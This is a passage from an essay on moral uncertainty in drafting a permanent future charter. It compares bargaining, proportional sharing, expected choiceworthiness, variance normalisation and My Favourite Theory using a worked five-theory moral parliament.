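How the drafter counts theories matters less here than in the random draws of credence. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions with identical scores changes nothing, because a gain raised to the power 0.1 times the same gain raised to the power 0.2 equals that gain raised to the power 0.3.

But as Greaves points out in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the formula gives almost no guidance if the person deciding has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. Such a theory never gains anything, so every product is zero. To use the formula, a drafter who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that nothing matters would have to leave that view out of the parliament.

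### Choosing the disagreement point

No fact settles what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose the disagreement point by whether it gives sensible results. They suggest several candidates. One is a fixed outcome such as doing nothing, which for a charter means leaving everything to ordinary politics. Another is a lottery in which each theory's chance of imposing its favourite option equals its credence. A third gives each theory the worst score it could get from any available option, even if no single option is the worst for every theory.

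The drafter could also fall back on the separate-vote result, since the parliament has already voted. The choice matters a great deal.

| If bargaining fails | Charter that wins |
|---|---|
| There is no charter | First six items |
| The separate-vote result stands | First five items |
| A lottery lets one theory choose the whole charter | First five items |
| Every theory gets its worst possible score | First seven items |

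When the disagreement point is the result of the separate votes, no package makes every theory better off. For example, adding digital standing hurts the human-centred delegates and the utilitarians, and adding the expansion share hurts everyone except the utilitarians. Since each theory can refuse a loss, the first five items stand. In effect, every theory can veto changes to what the majority has decided.

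Greaves uses the lottery as the disagreement point in her slides. It would give the utilitarians a 30 per cent chance of getting their ideal charter, and the Kantians and human-centred delegates 25 per cent each. On average, the lottery is worth 10.1 points to the utilitarians, about 25.4 to the Kantians, 23.8 to the human-centred delegates, 4.4 to the suffering-focused delegates and 26.3 to the egalitarians. Only the first five items give every theory at least that much. Adding the sixth, digital standing, would leave the utilitarians with 10 points, a tenth of a point less than the lottery, so they would reject it.

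The worst possible scores are −12, −9, −11, −18 and −6, in the same order. Measured from these scores, the first seven items have a product of 33.1, against 31.8 for the first six. The expansion share still lowers the suffering-focused delegates' score by ten points, but their gain now falls from 29 to 19 instead of from 11 to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. The suffering-focused delegates have little to gain when the alternative is no charter, partly because they dislike the survival guarantee. If they scored survival at +2, as they defensibly could, the expansion share would get in even if the alternative were no charter.

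Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a reason to distrust the worst-score method, using the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He is considering cash for poor people, a campaign for veganism and a plan to eradicate a disease that affects both people and animals. A fourth application proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals to find a treatment for migraine.

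| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Campaign for veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives each view 50 per cent credence. Without the rat experiments, the worst available scores are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins. With them, the first view's worst score falls to −50 and cash for poor people wins, so an application that nobody would fund has changed which of the others succeeds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose looking for the worst scores only among options that no alternative beats on every view. The same worry applies to a charter, because the 256 packages include some that no delegate would propose.

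No charter seems the most natural disagreement point, because an item that fails goes back to ordinary politics. But a drafter who has already held the separate votes could reasonably disagree, and would leave out digital standing.

The choice of alternative also affects the redrafted expansion share, which reserves resources only where somebody enforces the suffering ban. If the alternative is no charter, the first seven items now win with a product of 21.6, and the suffering-focused delegates get 8 points instead of 1. If the alternative is the separate-vote result, the human-centred delegates still refuse, because the first seven items would take them from 29 points to 20.

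### A guarantee decided by a coin toss

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let the bargainers choose lotteries between options. With the original expansion share and no charter as the disagreement point, a lottery beats every definite charter. The best lottery guarantees the first six items and includes the expansion share with a 48 per cent chance, which raises the product to about 20.0.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this sort of answer as a weakness, and give the example of James, who is dividing a philanthropic budget between poverty and animal welfare. The Nash solution can recommend splitting the money, which many people in his position want to do. But if the value of each cause rises in proportion to spending, it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner just as highly. People who want to split their donations would not generally accept the coin toss. They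 conclude that the method is cautious in the wrong way, because it can favour a gamble that is risky according to every theory as much as an option that is safe according to every theory.

The expansion share has the same problem. If its value to each theory is proportional to its size, the formula gives a 48 per cent chance of the full share exactly the same value as a guaranteed share 48 per cent as large. Almost any drafter would prefer the smaller guaranteed share to gambling over the galaxies. The redrafted version avoids this problem in the example, because guaranteeing it outright is better than every lottery.

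### One item at a time or all at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate their problem of small worlds with Jenny, who can either kill one person or let two die, and can give a million dollars either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50 per cent credence each in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless.

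If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the formula recommends tossing a fair coin for each. If she takes them together, there are four combinations to compare. Letting the two die and giving the money to extinction work scores 9 on both theories. Killing the one and giving to extinction work scores 10 on utilitarianism and −10 on common-sense morality, while letting the two die and helping the homeless scores −10 and 10. Killing the one and helping the homeless scores −9 on both. The formula selects the first combination by a wide margin, because that combination follows each theory on the decision that matters most to that theory.

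Settling a charter one item at a time would bring back the real lottery, with its 25 per cent chance of permanent human rule. When theories disagree over only two options, the Nash solution generally gives each option a chance equal to the total credence in the theories that favour it, if the bargainers measure each theory's gains from its worst score.

Bargaining over the whole charter avoids that, but the result still depends on what is on the agenda. Suppose a treaty already guarantees survival, so the parliament bargains over the other seven items, with the treaty alone as the disagreement point. The expansion share now gets in, even though no delegate has changed their mind and 90 of the 100 would have voted for survival anyway. The winning charter contains every remaining item except human rule, with a product of 14.9, compared with 12.0 if it also left out the expansion share. The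 treaty has already given the utilitarians 6 of the 10 points they would have had from the first six items, so the expansion share takes them from 4 points to 14. The suffering-focused delegates no longer count survival as a loss in the negotiation, so adding the expansion share takes them from 16 points to 6 instead of from 11 to 1.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are too quick to call the choice of agenda arbitrary. They propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a plan for their whole life, but Jenny can easily settle her two choices together, so she should. By the same reasoning, a drafter who can settle eight items at once should do so. This is a sensible answer to Jenny's case, but it does not help with the treaty, because a guarantee that already exists is no longer up for decision. Whether the expansion share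 becomes permanent would therefore depend on whether diplomats happened to secure survival first.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also quote the published version of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, which is more favourable to bargaining than the 2019 preprint. It concludes that bargaining is not obviously superior to maximising expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### Sharing in proportion to credence

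Kaczmarek and colleagues take their own disagreement point from the marketplace. In their example, Jane intends to give away her fortune, and is torn between a moral theory on which she should fund deworming pills for children abroad and one on which she should fund local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. They note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow a similar policy.

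In their theory, each moral view starts by owning a share of the person's resources equal to its credence. It may spend that share as it likes or make contracts with the other views. Earlier versions of this idea appear in Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) and Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*.

Contracts matter when the theories' spending would otherwise cancel out. In another example, Jane is divided equally between total utilitarianism, which recommends a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong, which recommends contraception. If half the money goes to each, the effects offset each other and the result is worth zero under both theories. If all of it goes to bed nets against malaria instead, the result is worth 3 under both. The Nash solution is therefore to put everything into bed nets.

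Proportional sharing suits the expansion share better than any other item, because space resources are divisible. The item doesn't specify the size of the share, but a 30 per cent credence in utilitarianism suggests giving it 30 per cent of the resources. Trade could improve on that, because a theory that cares mainly about people living nearby should be willing to give up distant galaxies for very little in return. Forethought imagines a future in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies, so that each group has something close to its ideal future.

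Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a person with resources and ask how to divide them among that person's moral views. Jane owns the fortune she is giving away, but the drafter of a charter doesn't own the galaxies or the freedom of the people who will live under it. Someone who thinks that nobody is entitled to distant galaxies, or that everyone owns them in common, has no reason to accept that a drafter's credences should decide who gets them.

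The other guarantees cannot be shared out. A charter can't give people 60 per cent of the right to leave a community, and letting them leave on 60 days out of every 100 would not satisfy anyone who believes in the right. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that proportional sharing gives no guidance when the choice is between separate options. Their first solution is to give each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to its credence, and to let the theories make contracts before the draw.

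They show how this works with 10 giraffes and 20 canaries trapped in two flooding mine shafts. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or leave both shafts alone, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. The rescuer thinks it equally likely that a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's or only a quarter as much.

| Choice | Value if the animals count equally | Value if a canary counts a quarter |
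|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts alone | 16 | 8 |
| A fair lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Both theories prefer leaving the shafts alone to the lottery, so they agree to do that whoever wins the draw.

For the charter, the lottery tickets give the third disagreement point in the earlier table. If the contract has to name one definite charter, the theories can agree only on the first five items. They could do better under a contract that leaves some items to chance, but it would give digital standing and the expansion share each a less than even chance of being included.

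In some disputes, no contract is possible. In another case, someone has 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent credence that they should not. The lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The philosophers' second solution, much like Newberry and Ord's, uses the lottery only for the bargaining and then picks its most likely result, which here is not pushing the man. That version seems much better for a permanent charter. It gives the first five items whether or not the contracts include an element of chance.

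The case for proportional shares therefore applies only weakly to yes-or-no guarantees. It gives a reason to use the lottery as the disagreement point, but proportional shares were originally appealing because every theory would actually receive its share. Under the second solution, the utilitarians hold 30 per cent of the tickets but do not get the expansion share.

### Threats

So far, the drafter has fixed the disagreement point, and no delegate can change it. Delegates who negotiate freely could try to make disagreement worse for the others. The main deal between the utilitarians and the Kantians leaves the human-centred delegates 9 points worse off. Suppose the human-centred delegates threaten to vote against liberty unless the Kantians drop the deal. Liberty has 60 votes and would fail without their 25. Carrying out the threat would lose them 8 points, but it would lose the Kantians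 10.

| Compared with the separate-vote result | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Kantians drop the deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The deal goes ahead and liberty passes | +9 | +5 | −9 | −6 | +2 |
| The deal goes ahead and liberty fails | +10 | −5 | −17 | −4 | −1 |

The Kantians should give in if they think it more likely than not that the human-centred delegates will carry out their threat. Doing so would lose those delegates a further 8 points, so they need a way to commit themselves in advance. If they have one, making the threat is worthwhile for them when the Kantians are at least 47 per cent likely to give in, even though it risks the worst outcome for both sides.

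The Kantians can counter this threat by making their support for the expansion share conditional on utilitarian votes for liberty as well as for digital standing. Liberty then passes with 65 votes without the human-centred delegates, and the utilitarians still gain 9 points from the deal. Liberty is the only one of the first five items that the human-centred delegates can defeat by changing sides, so they have nothing else to threaten. With a different distribution of seats or a higher voting threshold, this remedy might not work.

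Forethought's essay on compromise considers the same problem in a world where groups with different values control real resources. In its example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Both parties to an ordinary trade can agree that it leaves the world no worse, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

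Executed threats could do much more damage. In the same series, MacAskill supposes that people devote 1 per cent of all resources to making things as bad as possible. If a unit of bad counts the same as a unit of good, the value of the future falls only from 100 to 98 (99 minus 1). If bads count 100 times as much as goods, the value is −1 (99 minus 100), which is worse than nothing. This could happen even if goods and bads had equal moral weight, because some bads may take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them.

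Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth a substantial sacrifice, because most of the moral views it considers are vulnerable to them. The argument is about how much harm threats could do, not how common they would be, and Forethought says it has not looked into the subject in depth. Very little public research exists, partly because people who study threats fear that publicity will encourage more of them. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make contracts impossible to break, which would help honest traders who don't trust each other. The same technology would presumably also help Alice, whose threat works only if Bob believes she will carry it out.

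The Nash formula gives some protection, because delegates cannot gain influence by exaggerating how much they care. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that this stops an improbable theory with enormous stakes from dominating the outcome. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a bad enough disagreement point can still let such a theory decide it. Suppose one theory has 99 per cent credence and values option A at 10 and option B at 0, while a second has 1 per cent credence and values B at 10 and A at 0. If disagreement is worth −2,000 to the first theory and −1 to the second, the formula selects B. A small bloc that could cause a disaster it hardly minded would be in the second theory's position.

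### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

Bostrom's rule against blackmail is one way to stop threats between delegates. Another is to fix the disagreement point in advance, so that nothing a delegate says can change what happens if the talks fail. MacAskill also refers readers to Tobias Baumann's work on surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is a minor extra goal that someone adopts so that threats will target it instead of what they really value. Surrogate goals would be hard to use in the worked example, where every delegate can see everyone else's scores.

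Laws already forbid some threats. MacAskill notes that threatening violence is often a crime, that courts may set aside contracts signed under duress, and that Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if this distresses her. Legal systems have not drawn a line that excludes every threat that could destroy value. Forethought doubts that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably did so, or that such a system would last.

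A moral parliament has an advantage over a court, because the drafter knows what every delegate wants. The drafter could therefore let delegates vote against their own scores as a favour, as in the main deal, but not as a punishment. The human-centred delegates could not then vote down liberty, which they score at +8, to punish other delegates. The Kantians could still refuse to support the expansion share unless they got digital standing, because that is how they would have voted anyway.

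But this rule depends on uncertain scores. When a guarantee needs 67 votes, the utilitarians can refuse to vote for liberty unless the others accept the expansion share. Because they score liberty at −1, the rule permits this refusal as a hard bargain. A score of +3 would also be defensible, and the same refusal would then be a threat, although the Kantians would stand to lose ten points in either case.

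The suffering ban would make it illegal to carry out threats like Alice's, at least when the suffering was extreme. The delegates' scores don't account for this. The human-centred delegates score the ban at −2, but it would protect humans who care about animals or digital minds from extortion. If those delegates valued this protection at three points, the ban would have unanimous support. But the ban would deter Alice only if somebody could stop her wherever she was, and the power limit might not allow that.

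## Counting how strongly each theory cares

Bargaining and vote trading give a theory influence through what its delegates can offer or withhold. A drafter can also do without delegates and weigh the scores directly, by maximising expected choiceworthiness. This is the main rival to a moral parliament. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option if a given theory is true, and the scores in the worked example stand in for it. The drafter averages the five scores for each item, weighted by credence, and adopts the item if the result is above zero:

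Expected choiceworthiness = 0.30 × utilitarian score + 0.25 × Kantian score + 0.25 × human-centred score + 0.10 × suffering-focused score + 0.10 × egalitarian score

| Item | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 6.20 |
| Material minimum | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
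| Power limit | 0.60 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4.30 |
| Liberty | −0.30 | 2.50 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 4.30 |
| Suffering ban | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.35 |
| Digital standing | −0.30 | 1.50 | −1.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Expansion share | 3.00 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.30 | 0.95 |
| Human rule | −3.00 | −2.00 | 2.25 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −3.15 |

The first seven items pass, and they make up the same charter that the main deal between the utilitarians and Kantians produces. The expansion share passes although 70 of the 100 delegates would vote against it, because the utilitarians score it at +10 and 60 of the 70 opponents score it between −1 and −3.

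Averaging needs no disagreement point, so threats cannot affect the result. A treaty that already guaranteed survival would leave the other seven totals unchanged, whereas it changed the result of the Nash bargain. The possible charters also cannot form a cycle, because each has a single total. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* compares someone who decides this way to a chief executive with an advisory board, who must consider the advice but makes the decision herself.

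Two of the seven items pass narrowly. Moving three seats from the Kantians to the human-centred delegates would defeat digital standing, and moving five from the utilitarians to the suffering-focused delegates would defeat the expansion share.

### Why moral doubt might work like any other doubt

The fullest defence of the method is MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which argues that people should handle doubts about morality as they handle doubts about facts, by weighing each possibility by its probability. The book argues that it makes sense to give utilitarianism a 30 per cent chance even though, if it is true, it could not have been false, because the same goes for arithmetic. The thousandth digit of π is not a matter of chance, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

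They also describe Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat any animal that counts as a person but unsure whether a chicken does. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different methods, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she has before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

A drafter could likewise be unsure whether their doubt about digital standing concerns what digital minds feel or what gives anything moral status. The difference matters in a separate vote, because factual doubt shrinks a score without changing its sign, while moral doubt takes away votes. When the drafter averages, both kinds of doubt reduce the same product.

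Another of their cases shows why degrees of wrongness matter. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to have significant moral value or none. Two of her three options are each permissible on one of these views and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is wrong. She would never choose it if she followed her favourite theory or picked the option most likely to be permissible.

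### Whether a point is worth the same in every column

Averaging makes sense only if a point in the utilitarian column is worth as much as a point in the Kantian one, which the worked example assumes. Multiplying a whole column by a positive constant can change the charter, even though it leaves that theory's priorities unchanged.

| Change to the scores | Digital standing | Expansion share | Human rule |
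|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.35 | +0.95 | −3.15 |
| Double the suffering-focused scores | +0.75 | −0.05 | −3.25 |
| Triple the utilitarian scores | −0.25 | +6.95 | −9.15 |
| Cut the utilitarian scores by a third | +0.45 | −0.05 | −2.15 |
| Multiply the human-centred scores by 2.5 | −2.28 | +0.20 | +0.23 |

The first five items pass in every row. The last row makes human rule permanent although 75 delegates oppose it.

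Finding the right multiple is hard even for closely related theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If a drug would give Annie nine more years of life, a utilitarian counts this as nine units. A prioritarian might value a life at the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, the drug is then worth √25 − √16 = 1, and one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian units. If she is 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit seems to equal about 16.5 utilitarian units, so no single multiple fits both cases.

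Suffering-focused ethics raises the same problem. Supporters of a version that counts a unit of suffering as ten times as important as a unit of happiness might agree with utilitarians about happiness but think utilitarians greatly underrate suffering. Then the −10 for the expansion share should be much more negative. Or they might agree with utilitarians about suffering but think utilitarians overrate happiness. Then the scores should stay as they are or shrink. Both readings rank the charters identically, so the drafter cannot tell from the ranking which one is right. Doubling the theory's scores is enough to remove the expansion share.

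Some comparisons are easier. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count presumably give a human life the same value. Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child also allows a rough comparison. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that saving a child's life through charity costs about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much for even a one-in-ten chance of saving a child drowning nearby. So if Singer is right, giving the money matters at least ten times as much as keeping it would matter if he is wrong, and 10 per cent credence in his view is enough to favour giving. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance, so it may be permissible for someone with less than 1 per cent credence to keep the money.

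That estimate works because both sides value a child's life. It is hard to find a similar shared value that would connect a Kantian's +10 for liberty with a utilitarian's +10 for a share of the galaxies.

According to the book, utilitarianism with every score doubled is a different theory from ordinary utilitarianism, although someone certain of either one should act the same way. A drafter should therefore divide credence among versions with higher and lower stakes. If the drafter splits credence evenly between the current suffering-focused scores and scores three times as large, the average is twice the original and the expansion share fails.

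### Giving every theory an equal say

When theories have no exchange rate between them, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, a method that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The drafter rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same variance, then averages the scores, weighted by credence, as before.

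Lockhart earlier proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of someone who has 1 per cent credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. Lockhart's rule makes one lie as bad as that outcome, so it forbids her to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Equalising the variance does better because an absolutist theory puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale, which makes its spread large, so the rescaling shrinks it.

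Two more formal arguments also support using variance. First, a theory that rates all options as equal has no influence on the decision, and the distance from a theory's scores to the nearest set of equal scores is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence. The second argument starts from complete uncertainty about how someone's credence is distributed. A tiny increase in credence in any theory should then improve the expected result by the same amount, judged by that theory's own standards, and only equal variance achieves this.

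In the worked example, the options are the 256 possible charters. Each item appears in half of them, so an item with score s adds s²/4 to the variance of a theory's totals. Dividing each theory's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares therefore gives all five theories the same spread. For the utilitarians, the sum is 36 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 100 + 100 = 252, so the divisor is about 15.9. The other divisors are 18.2 for the Kantians, 19.8 for the human-centred delegates, 16 for the suffering-focused delegates and 15.3 for the egalitarians.

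| Item | Unadjusted average | Equal variance across all charters | Equal variance, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | +6.20 | +0.345 | +0.80 |
| Material minimum | +4.50 | +0.253 | +1.00 |
| Power limit | +4.30 | +0.243 | +1.00 |
| Liberty | +4.30 | +0.227 | +0.20 |
| Suffering ban | +2.35 | +0.153 | +0.50 |
| Digital standing | +0.35 | +0.033 | −0.10 |
| Expansion share | +0.95 | +0.068 | −0.40 |
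| Human rule | −3.15 | −0.211 | −0.50 |

When the drafter equalises variance across all the charters, the same seven items pass. Doubling or tripling a column no longer has any effect, because the division cancels it. But this is weak extra evidence for the seven-item charter. The invented scores all use the same scale from −10 to +10, so the divisors are similar and the unadjusted average already gave the theories roughly equal influence.

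The last column shows the results of applying the method to each item separately. With only two options, in or out, the rescaling turns every score into +1 or −1, however strong the opinion behind it. The average is then the share of seats in favour minus the share against, so the results match the separate vote, and digital standing and the expansion share both fail. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise variance only over the options in the decision at hand, partly because nobody could survey every conceivable option. On that approach, whether the two items pass depends on whether the drafter decides on the charter as a whole or item by item.

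### When a small credence decides everything

Critics of expected choiceworthiness worry most about fanaticism, which occurs when a theory with very little credence decides the outcome because its stakes are so high. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home.

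The robot has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. It has 1 per cent credence in a duty-based theory that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. Expected choiceworthiness averages the scores, weighted by credence, which gives −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right. The robot therefore goes right, although it is 99 per cent sure of a theory that favours going left. Szabo and colleagues prove that no rule can be more fanatical than expected choiceworthiness, on their definition of fanaticism.

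A permanent charter is especially exposed to this because it could affect vast numbers of lives over billions of years. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden comparing total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the highest average welfare. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If each person starts with one unit of happiness, the policy gains 6 billion units on the total view and loses half a unit on the average view. Anyone who treats a unit on one view as equal to a unit on the other must support the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that the average view is right.

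The worked example hides this danger because it limits scores to between −10 and +10. Total utilitarianism sets no limit on how much better a galaxy full of happy people is than a single well-fed planet. If the drafter multiplied all the utilitarian scores by 16, the utilitarians, with 30 per cent credence, would get exactly the charter they want, which leaves out liberty and digital standing. If utilitarianism had only 1 per cent credence, and the other theories shared the seats it lost in proportion, multiplying its scores by 30 would still put the expansion share in the charter. Multiplying them by 700 would give the utilitarians their way on all eight items.

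Theories that assign infinite stakes cause a worse problem. An absolutist might think that searching private computers is wrong whatever the benefits, and score the suffering ban at minus infinity because enforcing it would require such searches. Any credence in this view, however small, would defeat the ban. If the drafter also had some credence in a theory on which failing to ban such suffering is infinitely wrong, the average would be undefined. MacAskill and colleagues accept that infinite stakes break the method, since for any option there is probably one theory worth a tiny credence on which it is infinitely wrong, and another on which it is infinitely right.

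They don't think the drafter can avoid the problem by giving such theories zero credence. That would mean being certain that no evidence could ever change the drafter's mind, and they can imagine evidence that should, such as the voice of God announcing that absolutism is true. Their main reply is that a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary decisions, so whatever solves the problem there is likely to solve it for moral theories too. This is a reasonable defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it is less useful to a drafter who needs an answer now, because they also say that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

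MacAskill and colleagues add that the size of the problem depends on what we assume the theories agree about. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, but has 1 per cent credence that lying is absolutely wrong. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist view. If they agree about how bad a lie is, a life has almost no value on the absolutist view, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more natural, but show that even a small credence in the second is enough to favour lying.

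Szabo and colleagues would replace the average with something less sensitive to extremes. One candidate is the weighted median, the middle score among the 100 seats. They prove it is not fanatical at all. But an item's median is above zero only if more than half the seats score it positively, so for a single item the median gives the same result as the separate vote.

Their other candidate is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. If the drafter drops ten seats at each end, the expansion share averages about +1.2, and more extreme suffering-focused scores can no longer defeat it. But this works only because the trimming removes all the suffering-focused delegates' scores on the item they most want to stop.

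### Following the most probable theory

My Favourite Theory avoids both fanaticism and comparisons between theories, because the drafter consults only the theory with the most seats. At baseline, that is utilitarianism, with 30. The charter then contains survival, the material minimum, the power limit, the suffering ban and the expansion share. It leaves out liberty, which 60 delegates support. Rethink Priorities points out that under this rule a person should act the same way whether they are certain of a theory or only slightly more confident in it than in its rivals.

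The result also depends on treating utilitarianism as one theory. Suppose the drafter splits it into two versions with 15 seats each, which disagree about a rare case but score all eight items the same. The Kantian and human-centred theories are then tied as favourites with 25 seats each. The Kantian charter contains the first six items, and the human-centred charter contains the first four and human rule. Neither includes the expansion share. Moving one seat between the two tied theories would decide whether the charter protected digital minds or kept humans in charge permanently.

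MacAskill and colleagues give an example of what can happen if a tie between two theories permits anything that either one allows. John is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. He could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, which the radical pro-life view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, which the pro-choice view permits.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, avoid this by forbidding a person to follow whichever of the tied theories they have violated more recently. They also count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which the theories imply different choices. This settles what counts as a theory, but it splits most views into a great many theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions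 of prioritarianism. All 98 versions imply the same choice in the decision she faces, but under My Favourite Theory she should follow utilitarianism.

### Compromise and its price

Newberry and Ord argue that averaging tends to favour extreme options. Suppose option A scores 10 on the first of two theories and 0 on the second, while option B scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. If option C scores 4 on both, averaging never selects it, however the drafter divides credence or rescales the theories. If C scores 6 on both and the scales are comparable, it wins only when each theory has between 40 and 60 per cent credence. They think compromise options are often more appropriate, and that delegates in a parliament would find them.

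Rejecting the 4-point compromise is easier to defend than it looks, because each theory would get 5 points on average from a coin toss between the two extremes. But few people would want a coin toss to settle a permanent charter, so the objection still has some force.

In the worked example, averaging favors a compromise that the utilitarians had little reason to accept under simple majority voting. The redrafted expansion share averages +1.35, compared with +0.95 for the original, so a drafter who averages would adopt the new wording. But averaging guarantees nothing to any particular theory. With the original wording, the seven-item charter leaves the suffering-focused delegates with a single point.

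The better argument for the parliament is that it resists fanaticism. A theory's seats depend only on its credence, so its delegates gain no votes by regarding every issue as a potential catastrophe. The drawback is intransitivity, meaning cycles like the one that vote trading produces among packages. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major theoretical defect, but they cite a result by Nick Beckstead (2013) about uncertainty over facts, which suggests that any method must have some comparable defect.

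A long series of possible guarantees illustrates Beckstead's trilemma. The first is worth ten points on a theory that the drafter is 90 per cent sure of. Each later guarantee depends on a slightly less probable theory, but is worth a thousand times as much if that theory is true. In any neighbouring pair, the later guarantee looks like the better bet. A drafter who switches every time ends up with a guarantee that is almost certainly worthless, which is reckless. One who stops partway is timid, since at that point no increase in the stakes can make up for a small loss of credence. One who prefers the later guarantee in every pair but still prefers the first guarantee to the last has intransitive preferences.

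Expected choiceworthiness is reckless in this sense, and the parliament is intransitive. My Favourite Theory seems timid, because even enormous stakes for other theories cannot outweigh a one-point lead in credence.

MacAskill and colleagues can't simply object to the parliament's intransitivity, because their own methods for theories without a common scale also produce it. In one of their examples, a manager is torn between three moral views that rank three job applicants differently. Under their rule for such rankings, the manager should hire the third applicant, or the second if the first withdraws. They accept this, and cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people with circular preferences need not accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

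That danger is small for a permanent charter because the drafter chooses only once, but a reckless method can do all its damage in a single choice. Intransitivity therefore seems the less serious fault here, as long as nobody with an interest in the result controls the order of the votes.

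## Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool applied to charter items

A drafter can use software to do the arithmetic. In *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*, Shiller (2024) announced a website that he and Arvo Muñoz Morán had developed for donors who are unsure which moral view is right. The user fills a parliament with delegates, describes the projects that compete for money, and picks one of several methods for dividing the budget. In October 2025, *Navigating donation dilemmas* introduced a way to replace the moral views and projects by editing a spreadsheet. Rethink Priorities also built ready-made parliaments for health care, global health charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and time.

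Users cannot change the methods through the spreadsheet, but the code is public, so a programmer could add a new method. Rethink Priorities also offers Donor Compass, which has a quiz and an advanced mode. Marcus Davis, the organisation's chief executive, describes Donor Compass as a simplification.

### How the tool scores a project

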